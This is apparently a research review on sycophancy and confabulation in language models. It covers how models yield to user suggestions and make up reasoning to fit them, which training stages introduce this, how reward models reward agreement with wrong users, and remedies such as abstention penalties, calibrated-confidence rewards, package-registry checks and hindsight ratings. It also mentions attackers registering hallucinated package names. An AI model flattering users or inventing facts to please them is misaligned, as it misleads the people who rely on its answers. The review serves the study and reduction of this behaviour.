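Every model yielded more often when its own answer had been wrong. Feng and colleagues repeated the test with a suggestion attributed to a Stanford professor, and the same pattern held in every comparison except GPT-3.5 with reasoning. A wrong first answer is only a rough sign of ignorance, because a model can be confident in a misconception, and a correct answer can be a guess. But the pattern appeared in models from several developers, so weak knowledge probably does increase yielding. All six models are now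 old, and Queen and Zou found that newer models rarely abandon correct answers when challenged.

A model could show this pattern without any tendency to please people, because it makes sense to give another person's view more weight when you are less sure of the answer. Suppose a question has four options, and users who suggest an answer are right half the time and otherwise choose a wrong option at random. A model that gives A a 90% chance and splits the rest evenly should still favor A after a user suggests B, with A at 84% and B at 9%. By the same calculation, a model that gives A only a 40% chance should switch to B, because the suggestion raises B from 20% to 43% and lowers A to 29%.

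The professor's suggestion usually changed answers more often than the user's own opinion did, which partly supports this interpretation. When asked to answer directly, for example, Qwen 2.5 abandoned correct answers 84% of the time after the professor's suggestion and 38% after the user's. If the models were mainly agreeing with the user, the user's own opinion should have changed more answers. A professor's opinion is better evidence, at least on most academic questions. But a user who quotes a professor may appear to share the professor's view, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of evidence from the effect of agreement.

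A coin-toss bet like the one suggested for software packages would also test the effect of wishes here, because the user would hope for B without giving the model evidence for it. If the model switched to B more often on questions it had previously answered wrongly, the direction of its errors would depend on the user's wish, most strongly where its knowledge was weakest. Feng and colleagues' experiment did not include this condition.

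### Working backward to an answer

The reasoning that leads to a suggested answer can itself contain inventions. Feng and colleagues divided the chains of reasoning from three of the open models into ten parts each. At each point, they used a decoding method called Tuned Lens to estimate from the model's internal activity whether it favored its original answer or the suggested one. This preference developed during the reasoning and was not settled when the model read the question.

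When the model moved further toward the suggestion, its written reasoning often contained contradictions, miscalculations or made-up facts that supported the suggested answer. On questions without a correct answer, the reasoning tended to leave out considerations on the other side. A user who reads such an explanation sees what looks like an independent argument for what they already thought, but the model produced the evidence to fit the conclusion.

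This links a user's words to a confabulation more directly than p-hacking does. The suggestion determines which answer needs support, and the model then supplies a fact that would support it. This is also hard to detect from the style of the text, because the length, vocabulary and emotional tone of the reasoning hardly changed when the prompt contained a suggestion. Step-by-step reasoning made most models less likely to adopt the suggestion, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet adopted it about twice as often when reasoning step by step as when answering directly.

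As in the table of switched answers, the user had expressed an opinion rather than a hope. A model might invent support for any answer the prompt makes prominent, including one the user dreads. The examples therefore show that a model can invent support for a conclusion it takes from the prompt, but they don't establish that it chooses the conclusion because the user would like it.

### Whether the lean is strongest where knowledge is weakest

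The shopping experiment tests this more directly than studies of suggestions, because Liang and colleagues controlled what the model knew. RLHF multiplied the odds that Llama-3-8b would claim a wanted feature by about 21 when the list didn't mention the feature, and by about 16 when the list showed that the product lacked it. For Llama-2-7b, the figures were about 13 and 11. The difference between the two conditions was statistically significant for Llama-3-8b, and its direction is consistent with Shapira and colleagues' mathematics. But it is small compared with the overall effect of RLHF, which made both models more likely to claim a wanted feature even when the list showed that the product lacked it.

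The data-analysis experiments give mixed support. Miao and colleagues found a smaller gap between agents with opposite beliefs after removing the real relationship from the data, although random data should have left the agents freest to follow their beliefs. In Balani and Panda's experiment, the model resisted pressure completely when the summary showed a clear alternative explanation for the apparent effect, but almost always gave in to criticism when the effect was real. Allen and Peterson found the largest shifts among models that were good at the task. These results suggest that how easily a model can justify a different conclusion can matter as much as what it knows.

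When a model confabulates, it has little information about the subject, and often nothing in the prompt contradicts what it invents, such as a dog policy or an OLED panel. Both conditions should make it easier for the user's wish to influence the answer. The shopping experiment met both conditions but never reversed the wish, while the analysis experiments reversed the aim but gave the model data to work with. Adding a second group of shoppers with the opposite wish to the shopping scenarios would be enough to supply the missing comparison.

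## Where in training the bias enters

The shopping experiment compared two models before and after RLHF, but other stages could also make confabulations lean toward what users want to be true. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and the result is called a base model. Developers then usually train it to imitate example dialogues (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). Next they train it on preference data, using RLHF or direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO needs no reward model because it trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. After training, whatever a model reads before answering, such as a user profile, can also change what it says.

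Each of these sources would leave different evidence:

| Source | What we would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Base models already favor welcome answers |
| Example dialogues | The bias appears or grows after SFT, before any preference data |
| Preference data | Raters choose welcome inventions over unwelcome ones and over "don't know" |
| Reward model or AI judge | Scores favor welcome inventions more than careful raters would |
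| Context at the time of use | The same model's bias grows when the prompt reveals more about the user |

The bias could come from several sources at once. Unlike the other sources, a user profile in the context can only bring out a bias, not create one, because the model responds to it in ways it has already learned. Nearly all the research that separates these sources measures whether models agree with users, not what they invent.

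### Yielding before preference training

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, traced 30 open models from early pretraining to release, using 741 checkpoints (saved versions). In each trial, the model reads a short moral account, such as one where someone puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers write the model's first verdict so that every checkpoint starts from the same position, and they run each account with both "wrong" and "acceptable" as that verdict. The user then disagrees, asks something like "Are you sure?", or makes a neutral remark. The neutral remark serves as a baseline, because models often change their verdict without pressure. One checkpoint of OLMo-3 7B did so 46% of the time.

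Before SFT, most of the models were already more likely to change a verdict when the user disagreed, but this tendency arose at different points in training. K2-Horizon 3.7B had it from its first available checkpoint. In OLMo-3 7B, disagreement raised the chance of a changed verdict by 24 percentage points at the end of the first pretraining stage, and by 59 points within 2,000 more training steps, after the developers added data containing instructions. In Apertus v1 8B, the effect was 10 points in the base model, 27 after SFT and 30 at release. Training after the base model changed the effect by a median of 11 points, upward in some models and downward in others. This suggests that preference training is not the main cause of yielding, because the effect would then have been small before preference training and would usually have grown afterward.

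Later training had more influence on which questions a model yielded on. Huang and Cai used each released model's earlier checkpoints to predict which questions it would yield on, after accounting for how it answered without pressure. For Tülu-3 8B, the checkpoint from its own preference stage removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, while a different model trained from the same base removed only 19%. In the peanut cookie case, disagreement raised the chance of a changed verdict from 12% to 94% in Hermes-3 but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's chat model. Both models were trained from the same Llama 3.1 base.

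If confabulations behave similarly, RLHF could shift a model's bias from one subject to another without changing its average, and a test limited to shopping or software would miss the shift. The study covers only 240 moral accounts and 240 factual claims, each with two possible verdicts. It also shows when yielding changed but not why, because developers often changed the data, the training objective and the length of training at the same time.

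### Two kinds of yielding

Earlier studies disagreed about whether base models are sycophantic, partly because they measured different behaviors. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five model families on multiple-choice questions. In one test, the prompt included a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before the model had answered. Every base model gave weight to such claims, and gave more weight to a professor's than to those of a stranger who is usually wrong. Later training mostly kept this ranking.

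In the other test, the user responded to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models mostly kept their answers, but every later checkpoint abandoned correct answers more often than its base model. Released models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. SFT was enough to produce this effect. In the Tülu-3 family, the effect was strongest at the SFT checkpoint and DPO reduced it, while in OLMo-2 the effect grew at every stage.

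Yao and colleagues also separated how far a user's claim moves a model (the push) from how firmly the model held its own answer (the lead). They measured both in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. A model changes its answer only if the push exceeds the lead. Within each model, the push varied by at most a factor of two or three between loosely and firmly held answers, while the lead varied far more. Later training increased the lead, so released models often changed their answers less in the first test even though the push was as large as before.

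A user's hopes can sway a model more easily when it doesn't know the answer. Suppose a hope shifts the log-odds by 0.4 toward the answer the user wants. A chatbot that would otherwise say "yes" and "no" equally often will say yes to 60% of users hoping for yes and 40% of those hoping for no, a directional bias of 20 points. If the chatbot is 99% sure of the answer, the same shift produces a bias of less than 1 point. A weak tendency from pretraining could therefore substantially bias a model's confabulations, even if it hardly affects questions the model can answer.

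### Comparing SFT with preference training

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each training stage. One benchmark measures how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user argues back. Another measures how often it agrees with the user's stated opinion, and a third measures how far it validates users and spares their feelings when giving advice. The table shows the percentage of replies that counted as sycophantic.

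| Test and model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up correct answer: SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Gives up correct answer: OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Gives up correct answer: Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Shares opinion: SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Shares opinion: OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
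| Shares opinion: Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Validates in advice: SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Validates in advice: OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Validates in advice: Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The advice scores had already risen 27 to 35 points by the end of SFT. The base models' high scores in the first three rows may differ from Yao and colleagues' results because the tests were different. Users in Yao's test only objected, while users in this one also gave reasons and citations, which even a base model might treat as evidence.

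Yang and colleagues emphasize that the SFT checkpoints scored at least 92% as high as the checkpoints after preference training. For opinions, this comparison understates the change during preference training, because a model that ignored the user would still agree about half the time. After SFT, Tülu 3's excess over 50% was only 83% of its eventual size. The largest rise in OLMo 3's opinion score, 11.7 points, came after preference training, in a stage that used verifiable rewards.

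To look for a source of the bias in the training data, the researchers found a pattern of internal activity that separates agreeing with a user from disagreeing, then measured how strongly each dataset activated it. SFT and preference data had broadly similar averages, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many examples during SFT, and the four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all SFT data. Many of these examples described characters and used words such as "glad" and "pleased", so the measure may partly reflect a cheerful tone. In the preference data, preferred answers activated the pattern more than rejected ones in all three model families.

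Another study of OLMo-3 7B suggests the opposite. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that the model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during DPO. They also trained 15 models on pairs of answers written by different teacher models. The more sycophantic the preferred teacher was relative to the other, the more sycophantic the trained model became. Preference training can therefore pass on a tendency to agree even if no rater liked agreement, as long as the preferred answers come from a model with that tendency.

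The training stages are also not fully separate. Much of the dialogue data for the three models that Yang and colleagues studied came from leading commercial models, which had already gone through preference training. A model that imitates those dialogues may indirectly learn what earlier raters liked, and small scores for the preference stage don't rule this out.

### Training for warmth

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) reports a controlled experiment on the effects of training by imitation alone. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style without changing the facts. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o itself, to imitate the rewritten replies.

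The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on questions with known answers. Their error rates were 8.6 percentage points higher on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average effect was 7.4 points. When users stated a false belief, such as that the capital of France is London, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. The gap was 12.1 points when users also conveyed emotion. Sadness had a particularly strong effect, widening the gap to 11.9 points even when users stated no false belief.

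General damage from further training is unlikely to explain the warm models' errors. The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and the changes in their error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Instructing models to be warm, without further training, had effects similar to those of the warmth training, but weaker and less consistent.

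This route needs no preference data because each training example contains one reply to imitate, and nobody rewards replies for pleasing a user. A model can still learn to put accuracy second if warm language tends to accompany white lies and softened truths in the text it has already learned from. Training it to use warm language could then also lead it to soften the truth. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest this as one explanation, but they also consider that earlier raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness. All five models had already been through post-training, so the experiment shows that the effect doesn't require new preference data, but not whether it would occur in a model that had never learned from any. Repeating the warm training on a base model would help settle this.

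The trivia result is the closest to confabulation, since the plain questions contained no user belief for the model to endorse. But users rarely have a reason to prefer a wrong trivia answer to the right one. Warmth training might therefore increase confabulations of every kind without biasing them toward what the user wants to be true.

### What raters reward when the user is wrong

Sharma and colleagues found that an answer was more likely to be preferred if it matched the user's beliefs, but agreement is appropriate when the user is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta graded 41,783 examples from three preference datasets to see how often raters favored agreement and whether the user was right. They scored each answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The gap in the table is the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable,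 minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about facts | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

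Ties were the most common result in every dataset. In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, raters favored agreement more with valid factual claims than with contested factual claims or invalid moral claims. Chatbot Arena voters, by contrast, strongly favored agreement with invalid moral claims, perhaps because they were often judging answers to their own messages. This fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that raters favor sycophantic answers more when they wrote the prompts, though the datasets also differ in many other ways.

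The narrower version of the preference-training view holds that raters reward pleasing answers when they cannot check them, so the results for unverifiable claims are the most relevant to it. The gaps of 8.6 and 7.9 points are consistent with this view, but they are smaller than the gaps for valid facts, and Community Alignment shows a slight preference in the other direction. The comparison also covers only claims that users had already made. If a user asks about an apartment building without claiming anything, a rater cannot choose between invented answers by how well they agree with the user.

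If most users in a dataset are right, agreeing with them is usually correct, so a reward model can score well by learning to favor agreement. It may then favor agreement even when a user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train models on the human preferences to test it.

### How reward models and AI judges add pressure

Some reward models favor a user's mistake even when they would otherwise choose the right answer. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) selected questions on which a reward model scored the correct option highest, then added a suggested answer from the user and checked which option the model favored.

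| Reward model | Favored the user's wrong answer | Favored the user's right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

The three Skywork models were trained the same way but started from different language models, and their error rates ranged from 24% to 43%, so the starting model evidently matters as well as the preference data.

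Fein and colleagues tried to correct the problem by removing the direction in each reward model's internal activity that corresponded to agreement. Whenever this reduced agreement with wrong suggestions, it also reduced agreement with right ones or caused other losses. In these models, that direction seems to also carry information that helps identify good answers.

In the same study, all five reward models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it included a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer contained the doubt, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Training on such scores would encourage confident guesses, whether or not the user welcomed them. If the model also favored the user's suggestion, those guesses could be biased toward it.

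The instructions that tell an AI judge what to reward can add pressure toward sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, including empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make a judge favor sycophancy. For each value, Claude Opus wrote one set of grading instructions that emphasized it and another that emphasized its opposite. The set that emphasized social harmony told the judge to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", although the request to Claude had not mentioned sycophancy.

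The team trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B with each set. After 1,000 steps, models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of replies, compared with 36.93% for those trained toward the opposites, a gap of 2.95 points. The rate was 37.89% for models trained with a neutral judge, so emphasizing the values accounted for about two of those points. The gap grew throughout training, from 0.34 points at step 10. It was widest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. However, the researchers had chosen these values to find an effect, and 20 randomly chosen values shifted agreement in both directions.

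### The mathematics of amplification

Growth of this kind is what the formal analysis by Shapira and colleagues predicts when a score favors agreement. Their main theorem isn't limited to agreement. If *g* equals 1 when an answer shows some behavior and 0 when it doesn't, ideal training changes the rate of that behavior by

change in rate = Cov(*g*, exp(reward/β)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the answers the model gave before this training, and β and Z are defined as in the RLHF formula. If *g* stands for welcome inventions, training makes them more common exactly when their average value of exp(reward/β) is higher than that of the model's other answers. The theorem therefore applies to invention unchanged, but the measured rewards can't be reused, because scores for agreeing and correcting answers don't show how a reward model would score two inventions and an admission of ignorance.

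The average reward alone can also wrongly predict which answer training will favor. Suppose that "don't know" always earns 0.5, while 99 in 100 welcome inventions earn 0 and the other is convincing enough to earn 5. Inventions then average 0.05. With β at 2, training lowers the odds of a welcome invention against "don't know" by about 13%. With β at 1, it raises them by half, and with β at 0.5, it multiplies them by about 80, because a lower β lets training shift more probability toward the rare convincing case. A developer who tested the reward model on a handful of typical inventions would miss this effect.

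Shapira and colleagues also point out that raters can favor agreement with users on both sides of the same issue. A reward model could learn that preference from balanced data and train a language model to tell each user what that user believes. If raters also favored answers that match users' hopes, the result would be directional bias. But the theorem describes how training amplifies a behavior the model already shows. The tracing studies suggest that models usually already have at least a weak tendency to defer to users.

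### User profiles

Many chatbots now keep notes about their users and read them before answering. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how such notes affect agreement in 14 models, using 3,298 messages written for simulated users. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

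A profile of someone else made little difference, so the model seems to have responded to the match between the profile and the message. A long conversation about science and mathematics lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.45 points. Conversations that revealed a personality raised it by 1.70 to 2.55 points, even when the personality wasn't the user's. When about 32,000 tokens of science and mathematics separated the matching profile from the message, inappropriate agreement was 2.42 points higher than with the plain message.

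These increases occurred without further training, so a developer who tests a model only on messages from strangers may underestimate the effect on regular users. A profile could also reveal hopes that a question leaves out. A chatbot whose notes mention a tenant's dog can guess which answer the tenant wants about the building's rules. But a profile may also contain evidence relevant to the answer, such as the user's city or budget. The simulated profiles were also fuller and tidier than the notes a real chatbot is likely to have.

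### From agreement to invented facts

These findings apply to confabulation only if a user's hope influences a model much as a stated belief does, even though a hope usually carries no evidence about the answer. In one of the sentences Yao and colleagues tested, the user is "really hoping the answer is" a particular option. None of the sentences made the named option less likely, but merely mentioning an option had between a third and three quarters of the effect of the strongest sentence, in which the user insisted on it. An experiment on hopes should therefore compare "I hope the answer is yes" with a sentence that mentions "yes" without wishing for it.

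The model would also have to answer when it doesn't know. SFT or preference training could make a model both more deferential and more willing to abstain. Sycophancy would then rise, but the model would less often make up answers that the user wants to be true.

Finally, the training stage that increases agreement would have to change which answers a model invents, not just how many. Only the shopping experiment measured this before and after a training stage, and it found that RLHF shifted the invented answers heavily toward good news. Preference training played a larger role there than in most of the stage-by-stage studies of agreement, which is a reason not to treat agreement as a stand-in for invention.

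Researchers could test which training stage introduces the bias, because OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 have public checkpoints from each stage. They could ask every checkpoint two versions of the same unanswerable questions, with the user hoping for opposite answers, in a plain-text format that base models can complete. If the directional bias were 4 points in the base model, 5 after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and 20 after direct preference optimization (DPO), preference training would be the likely source. If it were 4, 19 and 20, the likely source would be the example dialogues used in SFT.

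## Training signals that could remove the bias

Developers can try to reduce how often a chatbot invents an answer, or how closely its inventions follow the user's wishes. The tenants' chatbot invented an answer 70% of the time and had a directional bias of 20 points. Training that replaced half of all its inventions with "don't know" would halve both figures, to 35% and 10 points, but 71% of the answers it still invented for dog owners would be welcome, as before. Training that only stopped the inventions from following tenants' wishes might give everyone an invented "yes" 40% of the time and an invented "no" 30% of the time, so the chatbot would still invent an answer 70% of the time. Researchers have measured progress on the rate of invention far more often than progress on how closely inventions follow users' wishes.

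### Penalties for wrong answers

To make guessing less attractive, Kalai and colleagues propose charging for wrong answers and stating the price in the instructions. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *k* points. A model whose answer has a probability *q* of being right then earns an average of

*q* − *k*(1 − *q*)

if it answers. This is above zero only when *q* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). A developer who wants answers only above a confidence threshold *t* therefore sets *k*/(1 + *k*) equal to *t*, which gives

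*k* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 points for 90%. For 75% it is 3 points, so a guess with a 25% chance of being right scores 0.25 − 3 × 0.75 = −2 on average. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train models with the simplest version, which gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. This puts the confidence threshold for answering at 50%. In the earlier example of the missing chart, with one right guess, five wrong ones and two honest reports, right-or-wrong scoring gave each honest report an advantage of −0.38. With the penalty, the average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so each honest report has an advantage of +0.71 and training makes such reports more likely. Abstentions have a positive advantage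 whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones in the group.

The researchers trained on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and tested on CRAG and three others. The table shows the average results for Llama 3.1 8B when it had to answer from memory.

| Training | Right | Wrong | "Don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Imitating "I don't know" on questions it had failed | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
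| Reward with a penalty (TruthRL) | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Right-or-wrong training increased wrong answers by about 10 points and eliminated abstention, as Kalai and colleagues' argument predicts. The penalty cut wrong answers by more than half, but accuracy was about one point lower than the untrained model's and almost six points lower than that of the model given right-or-wrong training.

The third row shows how abstention training can go wrong. That model learned by imitation to say "I don't know" to questions it had failed in all 256 attempts. It abstained about as often as the TruthRL model but often on the wrong questions, so it gave fewer right answers and more wrong ones. On GSM8K, which contains grade-school math problems, a model trained this way abstained 91.3% of the time and got 2.4% right, while the TruthRL model abstained 2.7% of the time and got 84.6% right.

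Even if the training works perfectly, a strict threshold makes the model withhold some right answers. Wei and colleagues also tried giving abstentions half a point, which raises the confidence needed to answer from 50% to 75%. On CRAG, with retrieved documents to consult, the abstention rate rose from 24.0% to 33.7%. Wrong answers fell by 3.6 points and right answers by 6.1, so about 63% of the additional abstentions replaced right answers. We would expect a share in that range if the model had been between 50% and 75% confident in those answers. Whether those abstentions were needless depends on how much a wrong answer would have harmed the user.

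A fixed penalty trains the model to use one confidence threshold, but a lawyer may want a stricter one than someone settling a casual argument. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to follow whatever threshold the prompt states. An earlier attempt had produced models that ignored the stated threshold, which the researchers attribute partly to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. In a group with six wrong answers and two abstentions, the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 at a threshold of 50% and 9 at a threshold of 90%, but after the division each abstention has an advantage of 1.73 in both cases. Without the division, the advantages are 0.75 and 6.75, so the stricter threshold has a stronger effect. Large penalties can make training unstable, so the researchers also scaled down the rewards for high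 thresholds as training went on.

With this method, raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions on which a 4-billion-parameter model abstained from about 19% to about 49%. The accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested. The method did worst on obscure facts, where confabulation is most likely. A larger model got only 8% right on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual knowledge, when it had to answer every question. When it could abstain, the accuracy of its answers fell short of the requested level by an average of 37 percentage points. That was no better than after ordinary right-or-wrong training, although the model answered fewer questions.

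*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) finds that training on verifiable rewards can teach a model to make claims it cannot support, and offers a way to predict before training whether a given reward will do this. Its experiments used small open models on a synthetic task, a coding task and grade-school mathematics, so the predictions may not hold for larger models or open-ended questions.

### Why fewer inventions can still lean

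As with right-or-wrong scoring, a model loses points on average if it follows a user's wish that carries no evidence about the answer. In principle, the penalty therefore discourages both making things up and favoring what the user wants to be true, but it can discourage the second only if users reveal their hopes in the training questions.

Suppose a chatbot knows just enough about each apartment building to be 70% sure that the answer to a tenant's question is "yes" for half of them and "no" for the rest. If it is meant to answer only when it is at least 75% sure, it should abstain every time. But if a tenant's stated hope shifts its log-odds by 0.4 toward the hoped-for answer, its confidence rises to 78% when its guess matches the hope and falls to 61% when it doesn't. The chatbot would then invent fewer answers than one that always guessed, but it would answer only when its guess was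 what the tenant hoped to hear.

These answers would still be right only 70% of the time, so they would earn 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2 points on average. Training on questions where the user states a hope would therefore teach the model to stop giving them, but training on plain factual questions would never expose the problem. TruthRL's experiments did not vary what a user hoped for, so they don't show whether the wrong answers that remained after the large drop were biased toward the user's hopes.

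One of the TruthRL tests came a little closer to measuring this bias. It used questions such as "Which is larger, A or B?", which put the candidate answers in the prompt and so make models more likely to pick one. The TruthRL model answered 16.5% of these questions wrongly, compared with 39.8% before training and 43.7% for the model trained to imitate "I don't know". But the questions don't favor either option, so the test doesn't show whether training reduces bias toward the answer a user hopes for.

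### Rewards for accurate confidence

A model can also guess openly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer together with a number for its confidence, *c*, and used the reward

reward = *y* − (*c* − *y*)²

where *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which meteorologists have used since 1950 to grade forecasts. If the answer has a probability *q* of being right, the average reward is

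*q*² − (*c* − *q*)²

The model therefore gets the highest average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right. A guess with a 25% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.06 if the model states 25% confidence and −0.36 if it states 90%.

Not every scoring rule could replace the squared term. Forecasters also use a logarithmic score, which has no limit on the penalty for a confident error. If training used that score instead, a guess honestly given 25% confidence would earn −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given 0% confidence would earn 0, so training would reward deliberate mistakes.

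On HotpotQA, where answers require combining facts from several passages, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.37 after right-or-wrong training and 0.03 after training with the combined reward. Accuracy was 63.0% and 62.1%, respectively. The benefit carried over only partly to six datasets that the model had not trained on, where the gap was 0.40 in the base model, 0.46 after right-or-wrong training and 0.21 with the combined reward. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the last figure is still a large error, and that the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

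This reward reduces confabulation without reducing the number of guesses, because a guess given with a calibrated confidence of 25% is not a confident statement. It helps only users who take the number seriously, and someone who badly wants the answer may not. The bias could also affect the stated confidence. A chatbot might tell dog owners with 70% confidence that the building allows dogs, but tell tenants with a dog allergy the same thing with 50% confidence. The reward would penalize this difference, but again only if the training questions included what users hoped was true.

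### Checking names against a registry

All the rewards described so far need an answer key. For package names, a registry can supply one automatically. *LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) uses the PyPI registry this way in a method called adaptive unlearning, which trains an existing model on its own output. The model writes code for a set of tasks and lists the packages it needs. Software looks up each name in a saved copy of the registry and sorts the text into real names, invented names and everything else. Training then makes the real names more likely and the invented ones less likely, while keeping the probabilities of the remaining text close to their original values.

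For an invented name, the penalty is roughly

log(1 + new probability / original probability)

The loss for an invented name starts at 0.69 and falls to about 0.10 once the name is a tenth as likely as before, which leaves little to reduce further. This keeps training from pushing so hard against a few names that it damages the model's other behavior. When a task stops producing invented names, the model rewords it and training continues on the new wording. With six rounds of rewording, the rate of invented names on test prompts fell to 3.9%. Without rewording, it stayed above 10%, which suggests that the model had learned to avoid particular mistakes in particular prompts.

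The main experiment used two DeepSeek coding models:

| Model | Invented names before | Invented names after | Coding score before | Coding score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 21.2% | 2.6% | 67.0% | 68.6% |
| 16 billion parameters | 27.8% | 6.1% | 77.4% | 73.2% |

The training used only 20 tasks, which Spracklen and colleagues had picked for producing many inventions, and the test prompts were 40 rewordings of those tasks. The results therefore show that the correction holds when the tasks are reworded, but its effect on unrelated tasks is less certain.

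In one example, the user wanted a Python web framework that supported two standard interfaces, WSGI and ASGI. At first the model recommended nonexistent packages called wsgi and asgi. During training, the probability of these names fell toward zero, while that of two valid names, uvicorn and wsgiref, rose from near zero to near certainty. The user would still get a recommendation, so the method can reduce invention without making the model less forthcoming. Rewarding real names and penalizing invented ones both contributed. In the smaller model, the rate of invented names was 12.1% with only the reward and 12.4% with only the penalty.

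An attacker can exploit the check by registering a name that models tend to invent. The registry then lists the name as real, and training makes the model recommend it more often. Nothing in the process would reveal the error. People had already registered some of the invented names in Churilov's study. Spracklen and colleagues recommend auditing the saved copy of the registry for planted packages. An old copy would contain fewer of them, but training on it would suppress real packages released since.

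The registry check reduces the rate of invented package names, but its effect on the bias is unknown because everyone in the experiment wanted a package. The check also covers only half of the coin-toss test proposed earlier for packages. If a user hopes that no package exists and the model falsely says there is none, the reply passes because it contains no name to look up. A reply also passes if it names a real package but credits it with a feature it lacks. If a developer relied on the registry alone, the model might shift from inventing package names that users want to inventing descriptions that they want.

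The same method could work for other things that databases record. Spracklen and colleagues mention bibliographies and programming interface specifications, but they exclude open-ended factual claims, which software cannot yet check reliably.

### Ratings that wait for the outcome

When no database holds the answer, later events may still reveal it. A shopper who buys a television because a chatbot promised 8K resolution will find out on delivery whether the claim was true. Ordinary ratings are given before then, so they depend on the shopper's expectations, which the chatbot has just raised. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the project that produced the RLHF models in the shopping experiment, tested a way to delay the rating without requiring a real purchase. After a simulated shopper decides, a language model simulates what happens next, such as whether the product meets the shopper's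 requirement. The rater sees this outcome before judging the conversation.

The researchers also scored what the shopper gained: 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement, and up to 1 for buying one that met it, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable option. When trained on immediate ratings, Llama-2-7b received an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its shoppers' average gain was −0.71. When trained on hindsight ratings, it received an average rating of 0.41, and the average gain was +0.18. In one example, the model trained on immediate ratings gave the false answer that two televisions had 8K resolution, whereas the one trained on hindsight ratings answered that none did.

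A study with 200 people gave similar results for Llama-3-8b. Participants chose a product with the help of one of the two models, rated the conversation, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and then rated the conversation again.

| Measure | Immediate ratings | Hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' first rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
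| Average gain | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

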